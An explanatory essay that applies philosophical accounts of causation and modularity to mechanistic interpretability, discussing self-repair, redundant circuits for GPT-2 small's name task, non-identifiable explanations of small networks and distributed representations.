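James Woodward's interventionist account holds, roughly, that X causes Y if changing X while holding other relevant things fixed would change Y. In 2008, he defined a system of equations as modular if it meets two conditions:

1. Each equation continues to hold under some range of changes to the variables on its right-hand side.
2. For each equation, it is possible to set the variable on the left-hand side directly, which overrides that equation and leaves the others as they were.

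Boone uses a mousetrap to illustrate the demand that causes be separable. One equation gives the hammer's starting position from the positions of the catch and the holding bar. Another gives the force of the snap from the hammer's position and the spring's strength. If we pull the hammer back by hand, the first equation no longer applies but the second still does. If moving the hammer also changed how the spring's strength affected the force, we couldn't separate the effect of the hammer from that of the spring.

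Mitchell argues that robust organisms often fail this condition. Her argument, as Boone presents it, goes as follows:

1. Up to 30% of knockouts have little or no visible effect.
2. Sometimes there is no effect even when every copy of the gene is gone, which suggests that the genetic network has reorganised itself.
3. In a reorganised network, a gene contributes in one way when another gene is present and in a different way when it is absent.
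4. We therefore can't alter one causal relation and leave the rest as they were, so modularity fails.
5. Interventionist explanation depends on modularity, so these systems require new concepts of causation and new methods.

Spare copies of genes matter little to this argument, because a biologist can find and remove the spare too, and the other relations in the network don't have to change.

Boone first questions what the silent knockouts show. Other estimates put their share at 10–15%, and many may have effects that nobody has looked for. The German Mouse Clinic used standardised tests to examine more than 80 lines of knockout mice and found previously unknown changes in 95% of them. Mice without one hormone receptor seemed normal until researchers made them swim in a stress experiment and noticed that they stayed wet for longer. A gland defect made their coats hold nearly twice as much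 water as those of normal mice. Biologists who took the earlier results as proof of reorganisation would have had little reason to keep looking.

### Feedback as an alternative

Boone accepts that some systems are robust, but argues that feedback is often the reason. A spider can lose two or three legs and still walk. But it walks badly immediately after losing a leg, because it still moves the remaining legs as if it had all eight. It recovers as feedback changes how it uses them. The lost leg made a separate contribution, which we can observe before the spider adapts.

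Purkinje cells, neurons in the cerebellum, adapt much faster. They fire in bursts that normally depend on sodium flowing into the cell. In 2005, Swensen and Bean partly blocked this flow with a toxin, and the bursts continued. The smaller sodium current changed the shape of the electrical spike, which roughly halved the flow of potassium out of the cell. So the cell also lost less positive charge, which offset the smaller inflow. Blocking sodium changed how much potassium flowed, but not how potassium affected the burst.

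Swensen and Bean also studied mice that lacked a gene for one type of sodium channel. The cells in these mice compensated differently. More calcium entered them, and it had a weaker effect on the potassium current it normally triggers. Boone counts this as modular too, because both changes are downstream effects of the knockout.

This is less convincing than the toxin case. The knockout changed the effect of calcium on potassium, which is itself a causal relation, and Woodward's definition requires the other equations to stay the same. We could restore modularity by adding a variable for the strength of that effect, with its own equation. But any reorganisation that follows a knockout is downstream of it, so by this standard Mitchell's cases would be modular too. The disagreement then depends largely on which variables we include. Boone concedes that causal relations may be modular only over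 a particular timescale.

Robustness also causes trouble for researchers who infer causes from statistics without intervening. They usually assume that causal routes don't cancel exactly. Statisticians call this assumption "causal faithfulness", which is unrelated to an explanation's faithfulness to a model. For example, eating fish might lower the risk of dementia through omega-3 fats and raise it by the same amount through mercury, so the data would show no connection. Exact cancellation is very unlikely for fish, but Boone suggests that robust systems may routinely produce similar patterns. Larger disturbances can reveal the connection. Purkinje cells, for example, stop bursting once they lose more than about half their sodium conductance.

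### A coarser or a finer description

Strand and Oftedal agree with Mitchell that some robust systems aren't modular, but they propose describing such systems at a different resolution rather than concluding that the systems have no ordinary causes.

One option is to use a coarser variable, such as "at least one of these genes is present". For GLH-1 and GLH-4, making this false means removing both genes, and the worm's fertility clearly depends on having at least one. This avoids the problem of the silent knockouts, but it doesn't tell us what either gene was doing. For a network that reroutes itself, the variable would have to cover the whole network, and the only possible intervention would be to destroy all of it.

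The other option is to trace the path in small steps. Strand and Oftedal count *x* as a cause of *z* if changing *x* can change an intermediate variable *y*, and at least some of those changes in *y* would change *z*. They test each step on a system that has developed normally up to that point, so that a backup triggered by an earlier step can't hide the effect. G6PD then counts as a cause of NADPH production, even though removing it barely changes the total. Patching allows this kind of test in a model, because an experimenter can record a component's value after an ablation and copy only that value into an otherwise normal run.

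Requiring the changes to match prevents some of the mistakes that come from using Lewis's chains. Suppose a dog bites a man's right hand, so he presses a button with his left hand instead and a bomb explodes. The bite changes which hand he uses, but the explosion depends only on whether he presses the button, so the bite isn't a cause of the explosion.

The boulder still counts as a cause of the hiker's survival, however, because if we test the second step with the boulder still rolling, the hiker dies unless they duck. Stepwise tracing in a model could similarly credit a component with preventing a problem that the component itself created.

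### Explaining what doesn't matter

Interventionist explanations describe what would change if something else changed. Gross (2015), in *The Relevance of Irrelevance*, argues that to explain robustness we also need to show what the outcome doesn't depend on. Suppose a cell makes a protein at a constant rate *s* and breaks it down at a rate proportional to the amount present, X:

dX/dt = s − kX

If the cell starts with an amount X₀, the amount at time *t* is

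X(t) = s/k + (X₀ − s/k)e^(−kt)

The second term shrinks towards zero, and so does the effect of the starting amount, X₀. If *s* is 10 and *k* is 2, the cell ends up with 5 units whether it starts with none or with 100. Changing *s* or *k* would change the final amount, which is the usual kind of dependence. But to explain why the amount returns to 5 after a disturbance, we need to show that the final amount doesn't depend on X₀.

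An interventionist could reply that this stability also depends on something, since without breakdown the protein would keep accumulating. Gross answers that this explains why one system has a stable level and another doesn't, but not how the stability comes about. The two kinds of information seem to work best together. The starting amount stops mattering because the rate of total breakdown depends on how much protein is present, so any excess speeds it up.

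Saying only that something makes no difference explains little, because the same is true of irrelevant details such as the colour of a clock's spring. The protein example explains more because its equations show how a disturbance fades. Similarly, the finding that removing the name movers hardly affects GPT-2 small's answer becomes useful once we know which later components offset the loss and how.

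### Are transformers modular?

Mitchell and Boone write about organisms, so applying their arguments to transformers is an extrapolation. Boone's appeal to feedback doesn't carry over directly, because information in a forward pass (a single run of the model) moves through the layers in order and never returns to an earlier one. There is also no recovery period like the spider's. When a model writes a longer text, its words become input to later passes, but the name task needs only one pass.

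Researchers can still separate a part's contribution from the model's response to losing it by measuring the part's direct effect, which is like watching the spider before it adapts. Removing a part and then continuing to train the model would be more like the case of the mice that lacked a sodium channel gene, because training would adjust the remaining weights to reduce the model's errors.

Ablation without further training does not change the weights. It replaces one component's output, and every later component applies the same function as before to whatever input it receives. In the version of BACKUP where B = u − A, setting A to 0 overrides the equation A = u. The equation for B still holds, which is why B rises to 1, and the output is still A + B. The full graph of a transformer's components is therefore modular by Woodward's definition, no matter how much self-repair occurs. Mitchell's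 fourth step fails here because a component can behave differently after an ablation while still following the same rule.

But modularity can fail in a simplified circuit. Suppose a researcher describes BACKUP by saying that A passes on the input and B adds nothing. This is true of the intact network, and it can be written as the equations A = u, B = 0 and output = A + B. But setting A to 0 in the network makes B equal 1, so intervening on A breaks the equation for B. This happens because the circuit is missing an arrow from A to B. Boone makes the same point about the mousetrap, whose diagram would be wrong if a hidden mechanism connected the hammer to the spring.

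Fixed labels also give poor predictions on the name task. If every other component's contribution were fixed, removing the name movers would eliminate nearly all of GPT-2 small's preference for the right name, but removing them barely reduces it.

Including every arrow would make the circuit too complicated to be useful. Each head can affect every head in later layers, so GPT-2 small has 9,504 possible connections between heads, not counting the MLP layers. A more practical solution is to label a component with a rule instead of a fixed contribution. For example, a negative head might lower the logit of whichever name the name movers promote, in proportion to how strongly they promote it. That rule can stay the same when the name movers are removed, even though the head's output changes.

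## When several circuits pass the same tests

Several circuits can pass the same demanding intervention test equally well. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data allow only one value for each of its parameters. By analogy, explanations of a network are non-identifiable if more than one passes the tests in use. OR has this problem by design. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether it also arises in networks that learn a task from data. They chose networks small enough to check every candidate.

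### Every explanation of a tiny network

The main example is a neural network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It learned to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1.

The researchers looked for explanations in two ways. First, they listed every possible circuit, ran each one with everything else removed, and kept those that always gave the right answer. They then tried to label each neuron in these circuits with a logic gate, such as AND or OR. Second, they worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm. XOR can be written as several formulas, such as "x or y, but not both" and "x without y, or y without x". There are 56 such formulas at the depth they allowed. They took two and used interchange interventions to search for neurons that could represent the steps of each formula.

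| What might have been unique | What they found in one network |
|---|---|
| The circuit | 85 circuits with perfect accuracy |
| The interpretation of a circuit | About 536 consistent labellings per circuit |
| The algorithm | Both of the two they tested fit perfectly |
| The place where an algorithm sits | 159 perfect alignments for the two algorithms together |

The network therefore has more than 45,000 explanations that pass, but not all of them are rival accounts of how it works. A circuit counted as one of the 85 if it gave the right answers by itself, and it didn't have to be complete or minimal. By that standard, OR has three circuits, {A}, {B} and {A, B}, and the third contains the other two.

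Many of the labellings probably also describe the same computation. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so its value is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron is an OR gate if we count both 1 and 2 as "true", and an AND gate if we count only 2. Méloux and colleagues accept either label as long as the labels of the later neurons still fit. The neuron is adding in both cases, and the labels differ because the explanation allows only two values.

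The two algorithms are harder to dismiss because they have different intermediate steps, and each passed every interchange intervention with some group of neurons. As with P and Q in the earlier toy network, the test checks only whether the outputs agree, so an explanation can pass without accounting for the neurons it leaves out.

### When there are fewer explanations

Méloux and colleagues then varied the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five. Among networks for which they found at least one explanation, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. The true circuit counts are higher, because the researchers checked only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

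Giving a network more tasks had the opposite effect. When the same hidden neurons had to compute several logic gates, the number of explanations per gate fell significantly as the number of gates increased to four, and didn't change reliably after that. This is presumably because the network had less spare capacity for each gate.

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* also reports significantly more equivalent circuits in wider networks. Its most useful finding is that simpler tasks led to networks with a single causal pathway but a growing number of redundant circuits, so the number of circuits is a poor guide to the number of mechanisms. Training methods that push most weights towards zero were only weakly related to whether the circuit was unique.

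These trends have opposite implications for language models, which are far wider than the toy networks but also perform far more tasks. Méloux and colleagues examined one larger network, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Its final layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' output, and each could be combined with any working circuit from the earlier layers. Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model this way, so researchers have to search for alternative circuits.

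### Two circuits for the name task

Chen, Jin and colleagues use the term Functional Anisotropy Hypothesis for the assumption that a model performs each task with one circuit, or nearly one. To test it, they searched GPT-2 small for circuits that do the same task but share as few connections as possible.

Their search gives every connection a probability of staying in the circuit and adjusts all the probabilities together by gradient descent. Once it has found a circuit R, they run it again with an extra penalty:

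loss = errors on the task + λ₁ × size + λ₂ × success of the rest of the model + λ₃ × overlap

overlap = (sum of the probabilities for connections in R) ÷ (number of connections in the model)

The λs set the weight of each term. The third term favors circuits whose removal makes the rest of the model fail. The last term penalizes reusing R's connections but doesn't rule it out.

On the name task, this produced two circuits, C₁ and C₂, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Each chooses the right name 100% of the time with everything else set to zero. They share 96 connections, or 4.1% of those that appear in either. On eight other tasks, mostly about grammar, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5% to 11% and were at least 91% accurate.

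C₁ and C₂ share twice as many connections as expected by chance, even though the search was set up to avoid overlap. Chen, Jin and colleagues describe the 4.1% overlap as close to chance, but their graph has about 32,500 connections, so two random sets the size of C₁ and C₂ would share about 46. The two circuits also share many more components than connections, so much of the difference between them is in how they connect the same components.

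The researchers next ran the search 20 times with the penalty and 20 times without it, relying on random starting points for variety.

| Search on the name task | Average size | In all 20 circuits | In at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the overlap penalty | 929 | 11 | 7,382 |
| Random starting points only | 987 | 20 | 6,560 |

All 20 circuits share 11 connections, and those 11 alone are enough to get the right name more than 90% of the time. The researchers see this small overlap as evidence against a common core. But 20 random sets of 929 connections would almost certainly have nothing in common, and together they would cover about 14,300 connections, nearly twice as many as these circuits do. The searches therefore concentrated on a limited part of the model.

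Other search methods also find different circuits from one run to the next. ACDC tests the attention heads within a layer in numerical order, although the numbering is arbitrary. When Chen, Jin and colleagues changed the order and used resampling, 174 connections appeared in every circuit and 608 in at least one. Edge Pruning kept more connections when its circuits had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, and those circuits also varied less. The two least similar overlapped by 34%, compared with 6.4% when the circuits only had to choose the right name. In the toy networks, extra tasks similarly reduced the number of explanations.

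### Does the model use both?

Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that their circuits differ from backup heads because the circuits are all active when the model runs normally, whereas a backup becomes important only after damage. If so, C₁ and C₂ should behave like the two parts of OR, and removing one should leave the other to do the task.

Removing C₁ from the model leaves 1,193 of C₂'s 1,289 connections, along with about 30,000 others. The remaining model is right 46.2% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, although C₂ alone is always right. Removing C₂ instead gives almost the same result, 45.8%.

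One possible reason is that C₂ can't work without the 96 connections it shares with C₁, which would make the two circuits different routes through the same bottleneck. Another is that C₂ works only when the other connections are silenced, because they overwhelm its effect when they are active. C₂ could then do the task in isolation but wouldn't do it in the real model, where the other connections are never silenced. We could learn more by removing only the 1,062 connections that belong to C₁ and not to C₂. If the model still chose the right name, we would have much better evidence that C₂ is a second mechanism.

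There is good evidence that the 20 circuits share a bottleneck of three connections, although they differ in hundreds of others. Chen, Jin and colleagues found these three among the 11 connections common to all the circuits. The three choose the right name 86.7% of the time with everything else set to zero. Deleting them from the 20 circuits lowered average accuracy from 99.6% to 52.3%. When the researchers banned all three from the start, their search found no circuit for the whole task with an accuracy above 80%.

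They reply that the three connections are indispensable only if we treat the name task as a single task. Mary comes before John in half of the sentences and after him in the other half. When they searched for a separate circuit for each order, they found sparse circuits that worked well without any of the three connections. However, splitting the task this way makes it much easier. If the right name always comes first, a circuit can succeed by choosing the first name, without checking which name occurs twice.

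They also removed the three connections from the otherwise intact model. Removing any one of them left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two reduced it to about 31%. If the three mattered only as a chain, removing one would have done as much damage as removing two. The connections must therefore also contribute in some other way in the intact model.

The three-connection chain suggests that a circuit can do a task differently from the model. It runs from the input to the first MLP layer, then to head 10.7 (the eighth head in the eleventh layer), and then to the output. Wang and colleagues classified 10.7 as a negative head, which normally attends to the correct name and makes it less likely. The circuit leaves out the inputs that determine where the head attends, so the head should attend equally to every position. It would then lower each name's logit once for every time the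 name appears. John appears twice and Mary once, so John's logit would fall further, and the circuit would favor Mary. If this is right, the circuit gets the correct answer from a head that makes that answer less likely in the intact model.

A search that can choose among 32,500 connections may create a mechanism as well as find an existing one. In 2020, Ramanujan and colleagues took a large image classifier with random weights and, without training the weights, learned which connections to keep. The resulting subnetwork was as accurate on a standard set of photographs as a smaller network trained in the usual way. The random network couldn't recognise images before the search, so the ability came from selecting the connections. GPT-2 small can do the name task, but a circuit's success in isolation doesn't show that the model does the task that way. Running the same search on a copy of GPT-2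 small with random weights would give some idea of how much the search contributes.

### Why there might be many circuits

Chen, Jin and colleagues also propose an explanation, the Distributive Dense Circuit Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model has many faithful circuits for the same task, with little overlap between them, because there are so many possible circuits that some are bound to have nearly the same effect. They link this to superposition, in which a model represents many features with overlapping patterns of activity.

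The argument treats each connection as adding a fixed amount to each logit on each test sentence. We can then describe the effect of a circuit by a list of D numbers, one for each logit on each sentence. Divide the range of each number into steps of width δ. If a circuit has s connections and none of them adds more than B, the number of possible boxes is at most

K = (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D

If there are more circuits than boxes, at least two circuits must fall into the same box, so their effects differ by at most δ on every number. A stricter version of the condition guarantees that some pair of circuits in the same box also has little overlap. If each logit changes by less than half the gap between the right answer's logit and the next highest, the answer stays the same.

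First, the counting shows only that two circuits agree with each other, and they could both be wrong in the same way. They would be faithful if they were also close to the full model, but the proof assumes this.

The condition is also hard to meet. By the proof's count, a model with GPT-2 small's dimensions has 12 × 13 = 156 removable parts, so there are at most about 2¹⁵² circuits of any one size. Each number has at least two possible steps, so even if we record only one number per sentence, such as the difference between the two names' logits, 153 sentences give at least 2¹⁵³ boxes, more than the number of circuits. The proof therefore does not apply to a test with 153 sentences or more.

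The 32,500 connections in the experiments allow far more circuits, so the counting could cover a larger test. But we have to assume that the effects of connections still add up after a search has removed 97% of them. Because of self-repair, they often don't add up even when researchers remove only a few heads. The theorem makes it plausible that some redundancy comes from sheer numbers, but it doesn't explain C₁ and C₂.

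### Many samples of one mechanism

Bayat Makou and colleagues also found many circuits for one task but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. (Jingcheng Niu co-wrote both papers.) The researchers asked whether a model uses different circuits for common and rare words. They used a copying task in which the model should predict D after a sequence like A B C D, some unrelated words, and then A B C again. The rule is the same for all words, so they could change how common the words were without changing the task.

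They used ACDC on five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They searched each model three times for each of four word-frequency bands and three times for a mixture of all four, which gave 75 circuits. The circuits depended on the band. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band overlapped by 38.5% on average, and two from different bands by 36.6%. The gap was small but statistically reliable in all five models. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were also bigger.

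Connections that looked specialised for rare words were almost as useful for common ones, so finding them does not show that the model has special machinery for rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues started from the connections that all five conditions share and added the ones specific to one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 points on the others. Adding the same number of random connections raised it by 1 point.

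The connections shared by all five conditions recovered less of the circuits' accuracy as models grew, from 71% in the smallest model to 14% in the largest. Adding connections that appear in at least three of the five conditions raised recovery to at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters. A strict intersection can therefore be misleading. If there are several equally good ways to complete a route and each search picks one, the route will be missing from the intersection even though every circuit has it.

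Repeating the search within one band gave similar results. In the largest model, only 21–27% of connections appeared in all three circuits for the same band, but the circuits were equally accurate on each other's test sentences. The researchers also copied the model's internal state at the last word from an example in one band into an example in another. In models above 70 million parameters, the model's answer followed the copied state at least 94% of the time, as often as when both examples came from the same band.

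Bayat Makou and colleagues call this pattern "phantom specialization". On their account, ACDC samples from a large set of interchangeable circuits, and the words used in the search slightly affect which one it draws. Similarly, ACDC would keep only one part of an OR, although the network's single mechanism includes both.

Their tests could have missed a real difference, so they built a case with two known mechanisms. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, either copying an answer from the prompt or recalling one from a memorised table, depending on the prompt's first word. In six of the models, removing attention heads damaged only the copying and removing MLP layers damaged only the recall. They then ran the same searches and comparisons on these six. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79% and worked equally well on each other's examples. Circuits for different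 rules overlapped by 21%, and adding the connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

The main result also held for a second task, choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject. Connections specific to one band were 94–99% as helpful on the other bands. However, rare words no longer had consistently larger circuits, so that difference may be specific to the copying task.

This is strong evidence that different circuits can come from one mechanism, but it doesn't show that C₁ and C₂ do. Nobody tried to make the 75 circuits differ, and even the least similar groups overlapped far more than C₁ and C₂. The transfer test wouldn't help either, because C₁ and C₂ already work on the same sentences. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that they can't tell from their results whether a model contains several mechanisms or just allows several descriptions of one. To find out, researchers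 would have to remove several circuits in a targeted way and observe what the model can still do. For the name task, the best evidence of this kind is that the rest of the model fails without C₁, which favours a shared mechanism.

### Scores that hide the difference

Researchers can easily miss this variety because of how they usually score circuits. In edge-level evaluation, only the connections in the circuit carry their normal signal. In source-level evaluation, if a circuit includes any connection from a component, all of that component's outgoing connections carry their normal signal.

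In the earlier example where S feeds two redundant parts, A and B, suppose a circuit contains S and A but lists no connection from S to B. Source-level evaluation restores that connection anyway. If the circuit also lists some other connection from B, B works too, and the circuit gets credit for a route it doesn't include.

When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the connections shared by all five conditions, switching from edge-level to source-level evaluation raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 in the largest. In the largest model, this took the circuit from almost complete failure to nearly perfect accuracy. Scores don't always move this way, as Miller and colleagues found when they rescored the hand-built name circuit. But circuits that connect the same components differently will look alike at the source level, and C₁ and C₂ differ partly in this way.

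### Every subset of twelve neurons

We can check every combination of neurons in a pretrained model if we start with a small enough group. Ömer Yavuz did this in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, a small exploratory study prompted by a demonstration from the interpretability company Goodfire. In the demonstration, removing 18 neurons from the model Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz wanted to know how many neurons must be removed to cause such a change, and whether removing different neurons could also cause it.

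The questions had two steps, like "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The intermediate answer is Simba and the final answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons in a small model and replaced their values with those they had when the model was given only the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). This made the model prefer the intermediate answer on 28 of 32 questions across three models, while overwriting 12 random neurons never did.

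Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons. The smallest subset that changed the answer had between one and eight neurons. In many cases, two subsets with no neurons in common each changed the answer.

| Model | Questions where all 12 neurons change the answer | Of these, questions with two separate subsets that do so |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 | 7 |

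Separate subsets were more common when the model's confidence was low. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the right answer led by less than 4 logits, and for 4 of the 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so the exact numbers don't mean much.

Still, we should expect a link like this even if all 12 neurons belong to one mechanism. Suppose each neuron lowers the right answer's lead by 1. If the lead is 2.5, any three neurons change the answer, so the 12 split into four separate groups that each do so. If the lead is 6.5, it takes seven, and any two groups of seven must overlap. The real neurons came fairly close to this additive pattern. The sum of their individual effects accounted for 84–90% of the variation between subsets, although the subsets' actual effects were somewhat smaller than the sum. The separate subsets therefore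 look more like SUM with a low threshold than like two rival mechanisms.

An earlier experiment in the same study shows how a group of neurons can pass the usual tests and still explain little. Setting 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero reduced the model's confidence about the capitals of countries by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The result also held for new questions. But the 12 neurons had nearly the same values on every question, and replacing them with their values from a different question changed almost nothing. The neurons mattered for answering, but there was no sign that they carried information about which country a question named.

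### Searching again after removing the first circuit

If a model has a second complete circuit for a task, we should be able to find it after deleting the first. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) tried this on four models, from GPT-2 small to Gemma 3 4B. Their task tests whether a model expects a person or a thing. "The bridge was inspected by the" should continue with a word like "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the" with a word like "storm".

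For each model, they found a circuit that restored at least 85% of the difference between the two kinds of sentence. They then deleted that circuit and searched the rest of the model, where the best new circuit restored less than 0.05% of the difference in every case. Deleting only the 20 highest-ranked connections had nearly the same effect, with the best new circuits restoring between 2% and 6%, about as much as the models could restore without those connections. Deleting other sets of 20 high-ranked connections always left at least 58% of the difference.

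Punzo and colleagues conclude that the circuit isn't one of many equivalent alternatives, at least for this search. They note that a backup might be spread over a much larger set of connections, or show up only with other sentences or with another measure of success. A bottleneck could also explain the result. The connection from the input to the first MLP layer was among the most important in their circuits, and that layer seems to prepare information for later ones. Deleting that connection could disable any number of later alternatives at once, just as removing S disables both A and B.

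Their circuits were also much more stable than those for the name task, overlapping by 80–100% across searches with different example sentences. But the method selects the connections with the highest estimated importance, so it is unlikely to return a different circuit that works equally well, whereas there was a reason to look for one in the search that found C₁ and C₂.

The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest, because neither found two circuits that do the same task without sharing any connections. Punzo and colleagues banned every connection in the first circuit and found no second one. Chen, Jin and colleagues only discouraged reusing connections, and when they banned just three, they couldn't find a good circuit for the whole name task.

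## Distributed representations

Every search for a second circuit assumes that a behaviour belongs to some parts of a network and not to others. This could be false if every part contributes a little, as a comparison of OR and SUM with 100 parts instead of two shows. In the large OR, each part is a complete pathway, so we can remove any 99 without changing the output, which falls to 0 only when we remove the last one. In the large SUM, each removal lowers the output by 1/100, and no part is a complete pathway because none produces anything close to the normal output on its own.

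*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes early experiments in which researchers disabled units of neural networks at random and saw performance decline gradually, which they called graceful degradation. A gradual decline makes it hard to list the responsible parts. Suppose the answer stays right as long as the large SUM's output is above 1/2. Removing any one part doesn't change the answer, but removing any 50 does. There are about 10²⁹ such sets of 50, and there is no reason to list one part over another. It would be more informative to report that the parts contribute equally and that the answer depends on their total.

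In one such step of the name task, GPT-2 small has to represent whether the repeated name comes first or second. Much of this information enters the residual stream in the ninth layer. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, copied it from sentences with the opposite order. Copying it in the residual stream after that layer changed the answer as predicted about 70% of the time, compared with 48% for the layer's combined attention output, less than 20% for the two most important heads together, and 0% for each head separately.

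Wu and colleagues conclude that all the heads in the layer are crucial. But their score counts only changed answers, so a head that supplies a tenth of the signal gets 0%, the same as a head that supplies none. The results show that the signal is spread over several heads, but not that every head is needed.

### More features than neurons

In a distributed representation, a concept corresponds to a pattern of activity across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many such patterns. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, which causes some interference between the features.

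Suppose two neurons represent three features, each with its own direction, 120 degrees from the other two: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The activity of the two neurons is the sum of the directions of the active features. A later component reads a feature by multiplying each neuron's activity by the matching number in that feature's direction and adding the results.

| Active features | Activity of the two neurons | Reading of feature 1 | Reading of feature 2 | Reading of feature 3 |
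|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If later components ignore negative readings, the code works perfectly for one feature at a time. With two active features, each reading falls to half its proper strength, and with three, the readings cancel out. The code is therefore useful only if the features rarely occur together.

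If only feature 2 is active and we set the second neuron to zero, the activity becomes (−0.5, 0). The readings of features 2 and 3 are then both 0.25, so the network can no longer distinguish them. The same ablation has no effect when only feature 1 is active. Neither neuron alone represents feature 2. In a layer with thousands of neurons, removing one would typically change many features slightly, which is partly why Chen, Jin and colleagues expect a task to have many circuits.

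### Which belief did the work?

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that in some distributed networks there is no fact about which stored item caused an output. They start with an example of how we ordinarily explain people's thinking. A butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train no longer runs. Either belief is enough for him to infer that the butler is lying. We assume that he used either only one of these beliefs or both, which would be overdetermination, as in OR, and that there is a right answer even if nobody can find it out.

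The question of which belief caused an action has a right answer only if beliefs are separate states with meanings, and one can cause an action while another plays no part. Ramsey and colleagues call this propositional modularity. They trained a network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output to judge 16 statements, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). Each judgment depended on many weights that also contributed to many other judgments. They trained a second network on the same statements plus "Fish have eggs". The differences between the two networks were scattered throughout, whereas adding a fact to a database adds one entry.

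They conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether a particular stored statement played a role in one of these judgments. They also argue that if human memory works the same way, beliefs as we ordinarily think of them do not exist, but they take no position on how human memory works. Neither OR nor BACKUP would correctly describe a network like this, because there would be no separate A and B.

The comparison of the two networks is weaker evidence than it looks, because training a network twice on the same 16 statements, from different starting weights, would also produce differences throughout. The main argument, however, depends only on the premise that the statements share their weights.

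Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, argues that even if no separate part represents a statement, it doesn't follow that the representation of that statement has no causal role. That would follow only if a cause had to be a separate part. Egan's counterexample is the gene for sickle cell anaemia. The structure that makes up the gene may have no special significance in biochemistry, but geneticists are still right that the gene causes the disease. The example shows that a scattered state can be a cause, but not how one scattered state could have an effect while another, in the same weights, has none.

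Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, took up that problem with a concrete network. They reject the idea that if the connections encoding one item are active, every other item in those connections must be active too. A network with two weights is enough to see how this could be. Let the weights be

(4, 2) = 3 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1)

where each term on the right is a stored item. On the input (1, 1), the output is 4 + 2 = 6. The second item contributes 1 − 1 = 0, so the whole output comes from the first. We can also delete the second item by subtracting (1, −1), which leaves the weights (3, 3). The output on (1, 1) is still 6, while the output on (1, −1) falls from 2 to 0. Both items use both weights, yet there is a clear answer about which one was at work.

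The example depends on the two inputs being perpendicular. In the network that Ramsey and colleagues trained, "Dogs have fur" and "Dogs have paws" share the whole code for "dogs", so items like these could interfere with each other. The example also depends on knowing how to divide up the weights. The pair (4, 2) is also the sum of 4 × (1, 0) and 2 × (0, 1), and the numbers alone give no reason to prefer either division. Ramsey and colleagues accept that a hidden separate encoding would seriously undermine their argument, but think it is up to their critics to find one.

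### Directions as separate causes

Researchers can look for such encodings by treating a direction in activation space as the separate state and intervening on it alone. To patch along a direction, they replace the base activation's component in that direction with the source's and leave everything perpendicular to it unchanged. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and others introduced in 2023, learns the direction by adjusting it until interchange interventions along it have the results that a proposed algorithm predicts.

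In superposition, directions are only approximately separate. In the three-feature example, suppose that only feature 2 is active in the base and none is active in the source. Feature 1 is absent from both, so copying it from the source to the base should change nothing. But its reading is −0.5 in the base and 0 in the source, so the patch adds 0.5 × (1, 0) to the base, which lowers the reading of feature 2 from 1 to 0.75.

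Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, made a good case for using directions to explain the name task. They trained DAS to find one direction in the residual stream after the ninth layer that encodes which name comes first. Patching along it changed the answer 74.8% of the time. They also had evidence that doesn't rely on the final answer. The direction was close to the one that most affects where the name movers attend (cosine similarity 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions). The heads that normally steer attention away from the repeated name write to this direction. No single head carried the signal, but their contributions added up to one quantity that later heads use.

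This answers part of the argument by Ramsey and colleagues, since a distributed signal can be a separate cause. But their argument was about stored beliefs, and the order of the names is information about the current sentence.

### Activating a dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues also trained DAS on the MLP neurons in the same layer, although earlier work had found that this MLP contributes little to the task. The table gives the average fall in the model's preference for the right name, as a percentage of the original preference. A fall of more than 100% means the model favours the wrong name on average.

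| What they patched | Fall in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
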